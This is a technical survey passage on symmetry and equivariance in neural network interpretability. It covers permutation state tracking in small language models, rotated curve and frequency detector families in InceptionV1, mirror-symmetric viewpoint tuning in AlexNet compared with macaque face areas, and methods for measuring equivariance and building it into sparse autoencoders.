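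*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B can use such a map for something else. The models usually predicted a valid next word when the walk was part of their own unfinished reply, but struggled when it was in the user's message. Yet their activations reflected the map about equally well in both cases.

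In another test, the prompt contained a walk followed by examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two steps below it. The models had to apply the rule to a new word. On a 4×4 grid, they were right about 40% of the time for rules of one or two steps. Randomly choosing a neighbour from the walk would be right about 30% of the time for one-step rules. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so difficulty with the rule can't fully explain the failures. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the learned representations are largely "inert". So when the prompt supplies the structure, the predicted shape is poor evidence that the model can reason with that structure, especially since simple mixing can produce the same shape.

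### Tracking permutations with fixed symbols

Associativity was the algebra network's weakest method, but it is central when symbols keep their meaning. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models, mostly the small Pythia-160M, on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. After each permutation, the model had to give the combined result of all the permutations so far.

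The models learned one of two algorithms, neither of which processes the sequence one step at a time. The associative algorithm combines neighbouring blocks of permutations, doubling their length with each layer, so seven doublings are enough for 100 permutations. Marchetti and colleagues used the same method in one of their constructed networks. The other algorithm first works out whether the result is an even or odd permutation, then combines blocks to determine exactly which permutation it is.

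Patching and probing support this account. Deeper layers could ignore exponentially longer stretches at the start of the sequence, and probes could read the results of exponentially longer sequences. In the models that computed parity first, a linear probe could read the parity from early layers, where some heads attended mainly to odd permutations.

For three objects, these parity-first models arranged the six possible results as a triangular prism. Height corresponded to parity, and each corner of the triangle paired an even permutation with an odd one. This fits the group's irreps. The sign irrep gives the height, and the 2×2 irrep gives a triangle of paired permutations when it acts on a point that one of the swaps leaves in place. Li and colleagues don't make this connection, and the match is weaker evidence than it looks. The irrep requires the pairs to be cosets, but every way of pairing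 the three even permutations with the three odd ones gives cosets.

The group doesn't determine whether a model learns the associative algorithm or the parity-first algorithm. Changing only the order of the training data could switch a model from one to the other. GPT-2 models were about evenly split, while Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the parity-first algorithm if they weren't. Training a model to predict parity beforehand made it more likely to learn the parity-first algorithm, which generally did worse on longer sequences.

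The simpler of two possible explanations for the contrast with in-context algebra is that the network there had little reason to learn associativity, since it added only 3.6% to the training questions that the other methods could solve. The other is that fixed symbols let the weights store the whole multiplication table. When symbols change meaning, the network has to look up each product in the prompt, and associativity requires several lookups in a row. Extra layers should make this easier, but they didn't consistently help Todd and colleagues' networks. In one comparison, networks with two and four layers scored 78% and 86% on associativity, while those with six to ten layers scored between 52% and 75%.

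The permutation results therefore don't show how a model would combine actions that the prompt defines. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use either algorithm to follow situations described in ordinary language.

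## Rotated and mirrored features in image networks

Symmetries are easier to test in pictures than in text, because a researcher can rotate or mirror a photograph and compare the network's activations before and after. Olah and colleagues made the first sustained attempt to use symmetries to interpret a vision model, and found ten rotated copies of one curve detector in InceptionV1. They found families of similar neurons by inspection rather than deriving them from the task or the statistics of photographs. They then used the symmetry within each family to reduce how much they had to explain.

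InceptionV1 is a 2014 image classifier that sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into a thousand categories. It is a convolutional network, which means each neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the picture, and its responses form a map. Shifting the picture shifts the maps, so the architecture guarantees equivariance to shifts but not to rotation, and any rotated copies of a neuron must come from training.

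### Families of detectors

The curve detectors are in an early layer called mixed3b. Each responds to arcs with a radius of about 60 pixels that bend in one particular direction. To check that the detectors respond to the same feature at different angles, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, rotated photographs that strongly activated one of them. The first detector's response faded, and the detector for the next orientation began to respond.

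A family of rotated features repeats after the smallest turn that leaves the pattern it detects looking the same, which is half a turn for a line and a full turn for an arc.

| Detectors for | Transformation | The family repeats after |
|---|---|---|
| Curves | Rotation | 360° |
| Lines | Rotation | 180° |
| Hatched textures | Rotation | 90° |
| A coloured centre with the opposite colour around it | Change of hue | 360° around the colour wheel |

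In colour-contrast detectors, rotating every hue by 180° has the same effect as rotating the image by 180°. For example, if a neuron responds to red on the left and cyan, the opposite hue, on the right, either rotation swaps the two colours. If a network had these detectors at eight hues and eight orientations, the 64 combinations would therefore give only 32 different detectors.

In all these cases, the transformations that leave a pattern unchanged form a subgroup, and a complete family has one detector for each coset of that subgroup. For lines, the subgroup contains only the rotations by 0° and 180°.

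### Weights that rotate with the features

If two neurons detect the same pattern at different angles, their weights should also be rotated copies of each other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes the clearest example, a family of fifteen neurons in mixed3a, the layer before mixed3b. Each responds to fine texture on one side and coarse or smooth texture on the other. This is useful in photographs because the main object is often in focus while the background is blurred.

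All fifteen neurons get most of their input from the same two groups of earlier neurons. One group responds to fine texture and the other to coarse texture, mostly regardless of orientation. The fifteen neurons differ in how their weights are arranged in space. In a simplified version with 3×3 grids of weights, a detector for fine texture on the left has weights of +1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and −1 on the right for the fine group, and the opposite weights for the coarse group. Rotating both grids 90° clockwise moves the positive weights for fine texture to the top row, which makes a detector for fine texture at the top. A researcher who understands one of these circuits therefore roughly understands all fifteen.

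AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet also have such a family, built the same way, about 30% of the way through their layers. *Zoom In* suggested looking for similar neurons in animals, and Neuroscience News' *AI Models Predict New Vision Mechanisms in Real Brains* describes brain cells that seem to match. Their receptive fields (the parts of the visual scene they respond to) have two parts that respond most strongly to different spatial frequencies.

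Curve detectors are more complicated because their inputs also have orientations. They get their input mainly from simpler curve and line detectors in the previous layer. Olah and colleagues found positive weights along the shape of the curve in the 5×5 grid of weights between an early curve detector and a later one with the same orientation. The later neuron therefore responds when a small piece of curve lies along each point of the larger one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same points.

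To get the circuit for another orientation, one has to rotate the positions of the weights and also replace each input neuron with its rotated version. If W(a → b) is the weight from neuron a to neuron b, and T is a rotation of both the neurons and their positions, the rule is

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)).

The rule implies that the weights between two families of detectors at evenly spaced angles depend only on the angle between the detectors, so they form a circulant matrix like the one for the seasons. For example, if two families each have curve detectors at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and we ignore their positions in the picture, the weight could be 1 between detectors with the same orientation, −1 between opposite ones and 0 between those 90° apart.

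| Pattern of early responses | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cosine | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sine | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The weights pass on only the two waves that go around the circle once, cancelling the rest. This helps separate curves from straight lines. A horizontal line resembles a slightly upward-bending arc as much as a slightly downward-bending one, so it activates opposite detectors equally and their effects cancel.

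Later neurons can also discard orientation. A circle contains arcs of every orientation, so a circle detector can combine all the curve detectors, weighting each one at the matching part of the rim. Other neurons discard only some of the orientation information. For example, a detector for vertical boundaries has similar weights for fine texture on the left and on the right, so its response repeats every 180° of rotation, although its inputs repeat only every 360°.

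These weights are direct evidence that the network uses its rotated features, since they show which later neurons depend on them and how. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) also tested whether the explanation was complete enough to rebuild the detectors. The researchers designed a network by hand using the same algorithm, and its curve neurons responded much like the originals across a range of orientations and radii. The match is approximate, and the real neurons have many small weights whose role the researchers did not understand.

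### A network forced to have rotated copies

People who look through hundreds of neurons for families may see resemblances that have no bearing on how the network works. Olah and colleagues therefore predicted that, if the rotated families are real, a network whose architecture forces neurons to come in rotated copies would learn the same kinds of features.

A network loosely based on InceptionV1 was trained on the same photographs. Half of its neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies, and the other half had to ignore rotation. In the layer mixed3b, the rotated half contained counterparts of several large families of neurons from the original network, including detectors for curves, object boundaries, small notches and the direction of fur.

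The architecture guaranteed the rotated copies, so their presence is not evidence. The informative result is that the copied features were familiar ones, such as detectors for curves and fur. But the researchers judged the match by eye and didn't report how many families of features lacked a counterpart.

The network's accuracy was "abysmal", which the researchers attribute to not having tried to tune it. Another possible reason is that a network that treats all orientations alike can't use the fact that most photographs are upright. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that forced symmetry improves image recognition.

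### Gaps in the families

The natural families are less regular than the forced ones, so treating the ten curve detectors as a group of ten rotations is an idealisation. If the detectors were evenly spaced, neighbours would be 36° apart and no two would be 90° apart. But Olah and colleagues could choose four at 90° intervals to illustrate the weights, and some orientations had no curve detector.

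Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found that some of the missing detectors exist as combinations of neurons. She trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and tested the resulting features with drawn curves of many orientations and radii. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations the known neurons didn't cover.

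She also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The sparse autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. When she trained the autoencoder with a stronger penalty for using many features at once, the combined feature got weaker and the two single ones got stronger. This suggests the combined feature was an error introduced by the autoencoder.

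Symmetry was a good guide here because the feature missing from a family did exist, and researchers had overlooked it. However, the number of orientations a sparse autoencoder finds also depends on its dictionary size. A large dictionary can cover a circle with many similar directions, as Engels and colleagues found for weekdays. The network may represent orientation continuously, with the neurons and the dictionary each sampling it at a limited number of angles.

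The layer mixed3b has several parallel branches, and Gorton's main experiments used only the branch where curve detectors are concentrated. She later trained on the whole layer and found that even the features most concentrated in that branch, many of them curve detectors, had only about 80% of their weight there. Some features may therefore still be missing from the list.

Other families of features have no underlying symmetry group, so the mathematics of irreps can't be used to predict them. Circle detectors come in many sizes, with small ones in early layers and large ones in later layers, but there is a largest one, so enlargement can't continue indefinitely as rotation can. Dog-head detectors come in versions for short and long snouts, and some features have one version for dogs and another for humans. Olah and colleagues count these as equivariance in a loose sense, although no simple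 transformation of the pixels turns a dog into a human.

### From rotations to left-right flips

Families of rotated features are most common in the early layers. In the middle layers, mirrored pairs become common instead, such as detectors for dog snouts pointing left or right, or for a person standing to the left or right of an animal.

Geometry explains part of this change. The mirror image of an arc is the same arc at another angle, so a complete family of rotated curve detectors already includes its mirror images. An S-curve needs a separate detector for its mirror image, because no rotation turns one into the other. Mirrored pairs therefore become visible only when features are complicated enough that rotating them can't reproduce their reflections.

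The content of photographs probably explains the rest. A small patch of edge or fur can appear at almost any angle, but whole animals and people are usually upright and can face left or right. On this account, the relevant symmetry group shrinks from all rotations and reflections in layers that detect patches to only the left-right flip in layers that detect objects. Olah and colleagues did not test this explanation.

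*Zoom In* traces two mirrored pathways for dog heads through several layers of InceptionV1, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other for three layers and then feed into neurons that respond to both directions. Keeping the two cases separate lets the network check that the parts are in the right places, rather than just checking for eyes, fur and a snout anywhere in the picture, as a simpler network could. For instance, the neurons that detect a head with a neck respond to the head only if it is on the correct side.

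### Whether single neurons are the right units

The study of families assumed that one neuron usually detects one thing. This assumption seemed to fail in the deeper layers of InceptionV1, where many neurons responded to apparently unrelated things. *Zoom In* described a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and denied that these shared a subtle feature. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. As a result, interpretability researchers largely turned to sparse autoencoders.

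In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who worked on the original studies, argued that this explanation was wrong. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same amount of data, but with later improvements to the architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both contain.

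The essay extends the argument to language models, where the evidence is mixed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. But even if every neuron is understandable, a model may use too many at once for anyone to follow. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 language models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Critics also doubt that the essay changes much. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers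 understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

Symmetry can't settle this dispute, because a network can be equivariant to rotation without exchanging one neuron for another when the picture turns. It could instead rotate its activations within a plane spread over hundreds of neurons. Families of rotated neurons are therefore a stronger finding than equivariance alone. Gorton's results show that a list of single neurons is useful but incomplete for curves in the original InceptionV1.

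### Neurons that respond alike to mirrored views

Neuroscientists found a related symmetry in monkeys before anyone explained it with image networks. Macaques have several connected brain areas that respond to faces. In the middle areas, ML and MF, neurons respond to particular views of a face. In the next area, AL, many neurons respond equally to the left and right profiles but differently to a frontal view. In the last, AM, neurons respond to a person's identity almost regardless of the view.

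Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, looked for the pattern of AL in AlexNet, another classifier trained on ImageNet. They rendered three-dimensional models of 225 objects in nine categories, each from nine angles between the left and right profiles. For every layer, they measured how much the activations differed between each pair of views. They then swapped left and right views in this table of differences and correlated the result with the original table. The correlation is high if a layer distinguishes views but not mirror images, and close to zero if its activations don't depend on the view.

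The results depended on the symmetry of the object:

- Faces, chairs, aeroplanes, tools and animals have matching left and right halves. Their scores were below 0.1 in the convolutional layers and jumped above 0.6 in fc6, the first fully connected layer, where each neuron takes input from the whole picture.
- Cars and boats also have roughly matching fronts and backs, so a side view is nearly its own mirror image. Their scores were high from the first layer onwards.
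- Fruits and flowers look similar from every side. Their scores were low throughout.

An AlexNet with random weights showed no jump in fc6, so the jump requires training. A previous study had found single neurons with mirror-symmetric responses in untrained networks. Farzmahdi and colleagues confirmed this, but under a stricter definition they found more than twice as many in a trained network as in an untrained one.

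### Equivariance followed by pooling

They explain the jump in two steps. First, training makes the last convolutional layers approximately equivariant to reflection, so mirroring the picture roughly mirrors the maps of responses. The next layer then pools each map, combining the responses from all positions and discarding their locations.

Suppose that a neuron responds to noses seen from the side, and reduce its map to a row of five positions. The left profile might give (0, 3, 1, 0, 0), and the right profile (0, 0, 1, 3, 0). The two rows differ, but both add up to 4. A frontal view might give (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), which adds up to 1, so the pooled response still depends on the view. In general, if f is equivariant to the reflection g, and h is a form of pooling that ignores position, then

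h(f(g·x)) = h(g·f(x)) = h(f(x)).

To test the pooling step, they replaced fc6 with a plain average over each map. The scores were very similar, so the jump doesn't depend on the weights learned in that layer. They also identified the quarter of each object's pixels that mattered most to the mirror-symmetric neurons. Moving these fragments around the picture mostly preserved the symmetry of the responses, so the neurons depend more on local features, such as noses and wheels, than on the overall arrangement.

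Six other convolutional networks had their highest scores at pooling layers or where their fully connected layers begin. A vision transformer, which isn't convolutional, didn't show this pattern, although it was trained on the same photographs as AlexNet. A symmetric task therefore doesn't produce the pattern without a suitable architecture.

Farzmahdi and colleagues tested for a different kind of equivariance from that of the mirrored pathways in InceptionV1. They asked whether each neuron's map flips in place when the picture flips. If one neuron detects left-facing snouts and another detects right-facing ones, mirroring the picture flips their maps and also swaps them between the two neurons. Olah and colleagues would count this as equivariance, but it lowers the score used for AlexNet. This probably explains why training reduced the score in AlexNet's first layer. Farzmahdi and colleagues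 attribute the drop to strongly oriented filters, and such filters can be equivariant to reflection only by swapping with mirrored partners.

The distinction also affects the second step. Averaging each map separately gives the same result for both profiles only if mirroring the image flips each map in place. If the network has separate left and right detectors, a later neuron has to weight them equally to respond the same way to both profiles, as the neurons at the end of the dog-head pathways do.

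### Changing the labels to find the cause

Training on photographs made AlexNet more equivariant to left-right reflection than to upside-down reflection, and least equivariant to quarter turns. The architecture of a convolutional network doesn't favour left-right reflection over the other two, so the difference probably comes from training. It could come from a symmetry of the data, because a scene and its mirror image are about equally common in photographs, or from a symmetry of the task, because mirroring a photograph of a cat doesn't change the correct label.

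Farzmahdi and colleagues separated these causes by training four networks with the same architecture on different data. None of the training sets was made up of human faces, but the researchers tested all four networks on faces.

| Training images | Label of a mirrored image | Mirror symmetry for faces |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | Same | Considerable |
| House numbers | No mirrored images included | Very low |
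| House numbers, half of them mirrored | Same | Considerable |
| House numbers, half of them mirrored | Different | Low |

The last two networks were trained on the same images, in which mirrored digits were as common as normal ones, but with different labels. A mirrored 7 still counted as a 7 for one network and belonged to a new category for the other. Symmetric data were therefore not enough, and the networks differed because only one task was symmetric. Few experiments on symmetry in neural networks separate the effects of data and task so directly.

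The third network could learn the symmetry without seeing symmetric objects, since a 7 doesn't have matching halves. But the category has to include the mirror image of each of its members. Animals and vehicles meet this condition because their left and right halves match, so the mirror image of a left profile looks like a right profile of the same kind of object.

The experiment is less clear about how the labels affect what the network learns. A network that has to tell a normal 7 from a mirrored one must preserve the difference through to its output. It could do so by learning less equivariant maps, or by keeping equivariant maps and weighting the left and right sides differently in the fully connected layers. Either would lower the mirror-symmetry score. The networks were also small, with only four convolutional layers.

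### Comparison with monkey face areas

The researchers compared AlexNet with earlier recordings of neurons in macaques looking at 25 people's faces from several angles. For each brain area and each network layer, they calculated how much the responses differed between every pair of images, then correlated the brain's differences with the network's. ML and MF matched the last convolutional layers best, and AL matched fc6, where mirror symmetry first appears for faces. AM matched the fully connected layers too, so the network doesn't separate the last two stages as clearly as the brain does.

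They then split each layer's activations into two parts, the sum and the difference of the responses to an image and its mirror image. The sum stays the same when the image is mirrored, and the difference changes sign. These parts correspond to the two irreps of the group that contains only the reflection and the identity, so the split is the Fourier transform for the smallest non-trivial symmetry group. The sum accounted for nearly all of the network's match with AL and AM, while the difference contributed more to the match with ML and MF.

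An earlier model of AL produced mirror symmetry by applying a simpler learning rule to a sequence of rotating faces, but only for reflections about the centre of the picture. The symmetry in the convolutional networks holds across the visual field. This fits the recordings better, because neurons in AL respond similarly wherever a face appears.

The comparison still doesn't show that brains get this symmetry by pooling equivariant responses, since other mechanisms could produce the same pattern of differences. The mirror-symmetric stage also isn't necessary, because other models go directly from particular views to full view invariance. The account makes a new prediction about monkeys. If the symmetry comes from learning categories that include their own mirror images, it shouldn't be limited to faces. Areas at the same stage as AL that process other objects should then contain neurons that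 respond alike to the left and right sides of a chair, even if the monkey has never seen that kind of chair.

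## Measuring equivariance and building it into interpretability tools

Researchers found the rotated families in InceptionV1 by inspecting neurons one at a time. This method misses any symmetry spread across many neurons, and it gives no number for comparing networks. Several teams have therefore developed numerical tests of equivariance, and others have built a known symmetry into the tools that extract features.

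### Predicting the activations for a rotated picture

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, proposed the most direct test. Let φ(x) be a layer's activations for the picture x, and let g be a transformation such as a quarter turn. The layer is equivariant if some map M satisfies

φ(g·x) ≈ M φ(x) for every picture x.

This condition means little unless the map M has to be simple. If the activations contain enough information to reconstruct the picture, one can reconstruct it, rotate it and run it through the layer again, and those three steps together count as a map. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore required M to be linear (plus a constant) and the same for all pictures.

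They tested AlexNet as follows:

1. They transformed a photograph and ran it through the network up to a chosen layer.
2. They applied a learned linear map to undo the effect of the transformation on the activations.
3. They ran the result through the rest of the network and checked whether it still classified the photograph correctly.

This table shows the percentage of photographs that the network got wrong. For unchanged photographs, it was 43%.

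| Layer where they applied the map | Left-right flip | Upside-down flip | Quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 44 | 75 | 75 |
| First convolutional layer | 43 | 43 | 44 |
| Third | 45 | 46 | 47 |
| Fifth | 44 | 51 | 53 |

A linear map repairs nearly all the damage in the first layer and most of it in the fifth. Left-right flips need no repair because they barely affect AlexNet. In the fifth layer, over 99% of the channels (each a map of one neuron's responses) were approximately invariant to left-right flips, compared with 18% for upside-down flips and 22% for quarter turns.

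The third step makes this a test of what the network can use. From the third layer on, maps fitted to reproduce the activations matched them more closely than maps trained for correct classification, but they left more photographs misclassified. However, a map trained on the correct labels could learn to help the classifier in ways unrelated to the rotation. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) adds that the test handles only affine transformations, requires an optimisation for each layer and gives results that are hard to interpret.

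Fitting a separate map for each transformation also ignores the group structure, which determines how the transformations combine. Four quarter turns restore the original picture, so applying the quarter-turn map four times should restore the activations, but the fit doesn't enforce this. *Algebraic Priors for Approximately Equivariant Networks* (2025) describes autoencoders trained with a penalty for breaking such rules. For a transformation that undoes itself, such as a reflection, the learned matrices had roughly equal numbers of eigenvalues +1 and −1. Representation theory predicts this balance because, for every picture and its mirror image, reflection leaves the sum of their vectors unchanged and flips the sign of the difference.

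### Very small transformations

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, avoided fitting a map by studying transformations that are almost too small to see. Rotate a picture by a tiny angle t, run the network f, rotate the output back by t, and measure how fast the result changes as t moves away from zero. This rate is called the Lie derivative:

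d/dt [ρ_out(t)⁻¹ f(ρ_in(t)x)] at t = 0,

where ρ_in(t) and ρ_out(t) rotate the input and the output. It is zero if the network is equivariant. The output of a classifier is a list of scores, which shouldn't rotate, so the derivative is just the rate at which the scores change. Gruver and colleagues squared it and averaged it over pictures to get a single error for each network.

A network's equivariance error is the sum of its layers' errors, each multiplied by how much the later layers amplify it. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from layers that shrink the image and from nonlinearities such as ReLU. In vision transformers, the largest source was the first step, which cuts the image into patches.

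The common cause is aliasing, which occurs when a grid is too coarse for the pattern on it. On a row of eight pixels, a wave with seven cycles takes the same values as a wave with one cycle. If the seven-cycle wave moves slightly to the right, the one-cycle wave on the grid appears to move left, seven times as far. ReLU contributes to the problem because it puts sharp corners into smooth waves, which adds waves with more cycles.

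Gruver and colleagues then compared 410 pretrained image classifiers. At equal accuracy, they found no significant difference in shift equivariance between convolutional networks and transformers, even though convolutional networks were designed to respect shifts. Some trained transformers were more equivariant than convolutional networks. More accurate models had lower equivariance errors. Larger models, more data and better training methods could reduce the error more than an architectural change designed to prevent aliasing.

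This comparison concerns the final scores, so it shows that accurate networks give stable answers when a picture moves slightly, but not that they contain families of shifted or rotated features. The transformations were also tiny, although two other measures with shifts of up to ten pixels gave similar trends. The learned symmetry was weaker on unfamiliar pictures. For both kinds of architecture, errors were higher on test photographs than on training photographs, and higher still on medical images.

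### Comparing similarities before and after

To calculate the Lie derivative, a researcher has to specify how the output should transform. This is easy for a list of scores but not for a hidden layer, where a rotation might mix many neurons in an unknown way. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, October 2026) proposed two tests that don't need this information.

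The first uses the fact that, in an equivariant layer, the activations for a picture and for its rotated copy determine each other exactly. Normalised mutual information measures this. If X and Y are the two sets of activations, it equals

2I(X; Y) / (H(X) + H(Y)),

where I is the information they share and H is the information in each. The value is 1 if each determines the other.

Schlesinger and colleagues calculated the equivariance score for all 65,536 black-and-white images of 4×4 pixels, using a filter that detects edges in one direction. Half a turn reverses the sign of this filter's output, and the score was 1, although they hadn't specified the sign change in advance. The filter isn't equivariant to quarter turns, and the score for a quarter turn was 0.195.

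A score of 1 is necessary for equivariance but doesn't prove it. If every picture produces a different output, any pairing of outputs, even a random one, is one-to-one. When the researchers kept all 16 bits of each image and applied no filter, shuffled pairs also scored 1. Real activations almost never repeat exactly, so this test is impractical for them.

The second test measures how well the geometry of the activations is preserved when the pictures are rotated. The researchers calculated the similarity between the activations for every pair of pictures, did the same for the rotated pictures, centred the two tables, and took their cosine similarity, which is called centred kernel alignment (CKA). If rotating the pictures only rotates or reflects the activation space, all the similarities stay the same and CKA is 1. Apart from overall scale and centring, a CKA of 1 means that the activfations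 satisfy M(g·x, g·y) = M(x, y), the same condition that the theory of chords and months applies to word statistics.

The Lie derivative and CKA gave different rankings for networks that process sets of points in space. Lower numbers should mean more equivariance.

| Network | Lie derivative error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly equivariant by design | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Ordinary, trained on rotated examples | 0.370 | 0.009 |
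| Ordinary, trained without them | 0.641 | 0.042 |
| Untrained | 0.252 | 0.460 |

Both measures gave a lower error for the network trained on rotated examples than for the one trained without them. But the Lie derivative ranked the exactly equivariant network last and the untrained one first, while CKA did the reverse. The untrained network did well on the Lie derivative because its output hardly changes whatever the input is. This doesn't undermine the comparison of 410 classifiers, because the assumption about the output was correct there.

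CKA barely detects aliasing, which the Lie derivative detected well, and it can give a low score to an equivariant layer if the rotation stretches the activation space. *SEIS* (2026) offers another measure that needs no specified map and scores equivariance and invariance separately. Schlesinger and colleagues found that its equivariance score drops when a rotation mixes channels as well as moving them around the picture.

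Using CKA, they also found that training on rotated examples made the final layer more equivariant in most of their tasks. Adding colour to black-and-white pictures was an exception, perhaps because it depends more on texture than on position.

### Learning a symmetry from incomplete examples

Training data rarely show every object in every pose. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, asked whether a network that has seen some classes in every pose can recognise another class in a pose missing from that class's training examples.

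One study used handwritten digits rotated by multiples of 45° and left the upright pose of one digit, such as 5, out of the training data. A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did well on ordinary test images but much worse on upright 5s. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help, so the networks didn't show the delayed generalisation seen in modular addition. Adding angles between the existing ones did help.

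Their explanation starts from a known result that extremely wide networks behave like kernel regression, a method that labels a new picture according to its similarity to the training pictures. The architecture determines how to measure similarity. Suppose that the poses of two objects alternate around a circle, with labels +1 and −1. The similarity matrix is then circulant, and Perin and Deny prove that the error for a single missing picture is

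(1/λ_alt) / (average of 1/λ),

where the λ are the eigenvalues of the matrix and λ_alt belongs to the alternating pattern, which matches the labels.

For example, in the matrix for the four seasons, let winter and summer stand for two poses of a mug, labelled +1, and spring and autumn for two poses of a jug, labelled −1. We remove one picture of the mug and predict its label.

| | Mug resembles jug | Mug resembles its other pose |
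|---|---|---|
| Similarity between mug and jug | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Similarity between two poses of one object | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Eigenvalues (constant, two waves, alternating) | 2.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | 1.9, 0.5, 0.5, 1.1 |
| Error | 2.51 | 0.67 |
| Predicted label | −1.51 (jug) | 0.33 (mug) |

The prediction is right only when the missing picture looks more like the other pose of the mug than like the jug. More generally, the error is small if the classes are easy to tell apart or if the poses are close enough together that the missing one has near neighbours of the same class. The network never has to learn what a rotation is, and its accuracy improves gradually as the poses get closer together.

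The architecture can also supply the symmetry. A convolutional network that averages each feature map over all positions gives the same output for every shifted copy of a picture (if the picture wraps around at the edges), so its error for a missing shift is zero. This kind of network also did well on missing rotations, though not perfectly. Perin and Deny suspect this is because rotated copies share local features, but they don't have a full explanation.

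The researchers conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning symmetries that aren't built into the architecture. That is too broad, because the transformer trained on modular addition learned from 30% of the addition table and got nearly all the rest right. Kernel theory assumes that a network's features stay fixed during training, whereas that transformer had to develop its circular representations of the numbers. The conclusion is better supported for image classification, where the theory's predictions roughly matched normally trained networks of ordinary width. However, the researchers had to average the similarities to make the matrix circulant, and they used only 13 examples of each digit in the test with all ten digits.

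The failure on upright 5s is compatible with a success that Gruver and colleagues report, because their training data showed every digit at all angles. They further trained a pretrained vision transformer on these handwritten digits, and it then misclassified 1.14% of the test digits. Networks with rotation built in misclassified between 0.68% and 2.28%.

*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) examines a different gap in the training data by testing models on transformations larger than any in training. Across the architectures tested, invariance to scaling appeared easiest to learn and invariance to shifts hardest.

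### A dictionary with a block for every rotation

If researchers already know the relevant group, they can build it into a tool for finding features. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) did this for the layer of InceptionV1 that contains the curve detectors. She rotated each photograph by multiples of 22.5°, with and without a flip, to make 32 versions. She recorded the layer's activations at the same point of the scene in every version.

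A group crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that takes only the original photograph's activations as input and learns to predict the activations for all 32 versions. Each feature's dictionary vector therefore has 32 blocks, one per version. Each block describes how the layer responds when the feature's pattern appears in that orientation.

A simplified case with four rotations shows why this is useful. Let a, b, c and d be the layer's responses to an arc at four angles, and let h and v be its responses to a horizontal and a vertical line.

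| Feature | No rotation | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First arc | a | b | c | d |
| Second arc | b | c | d | a |
| Horizontal line | h | v | h | v |

Moving the blocks of the second arc's vector by one place gives the first arc's vector, so the two features belong to the same family. To find such pairs automatically, Gorton tried all 32 rearrangements of the blocks and kept the highest cosine similarity. Comparing the blocks within one vector shows the feature's own symmetry. The line, for example, repeats after a 180° rotation.

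When Gorton plotted the features by these similarities, they formed clusters that largely matched the families Olah and colleagues had found by hand. Features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder formed less distinct clusters. However, she compared those features by plain cosine similarity, which does not account for rotation, so the difference may come partly from the similarity measure. The block patterns she displayed, for three features ranging from a curve to a line, had the expected symmetries.

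This evidence is mostly visual. Gorton didn't score how well the clusters matched the known families or test whether changing a feature affects the classifier. Matching blocks also don't prove that the network is equivariant. If we list any network's responses to every rotation of a picture, starting from a rotated copy only reorders the list. The crosscoder is therefore more useful for sorting features under a chosen group than for testing whether the network is equivariant to that group.

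### Separating a feature from its orientation

A dictionary with one block per transformation grows with the size of the group. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Erdogan and Lucic, 2025) replaced the blocks with a single matrix that maps the activations for an image to those for its rotated copy.

They wanted to avoid a problem with ordinary sparse autoencoders, which may need four separate features for the same shape of galaxy in four orientations. If ψ(x) stands for the activations and g for a quarter turn, their model is

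ψ(gᵖ·x) ≈ Mᵖ(z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …).

The directions Dᵢ are the features, and their strengths zᵢ are the same for all rotated copies of a picture. The matrix M represents a quarter turn, and Mᵖ represents p quarter turns. A second matrix represents flips.

Erdogan and Lucic trained the autoencoder to give approximately the same result for every orientation, and separately trained M to predict the activations for rotated pictures. Because M has to work for one, two, three and four quarter turns, the training also pushes M⁴ towards the identity. Lenc and Vedaldi fitted their maps separately, without this constraint.

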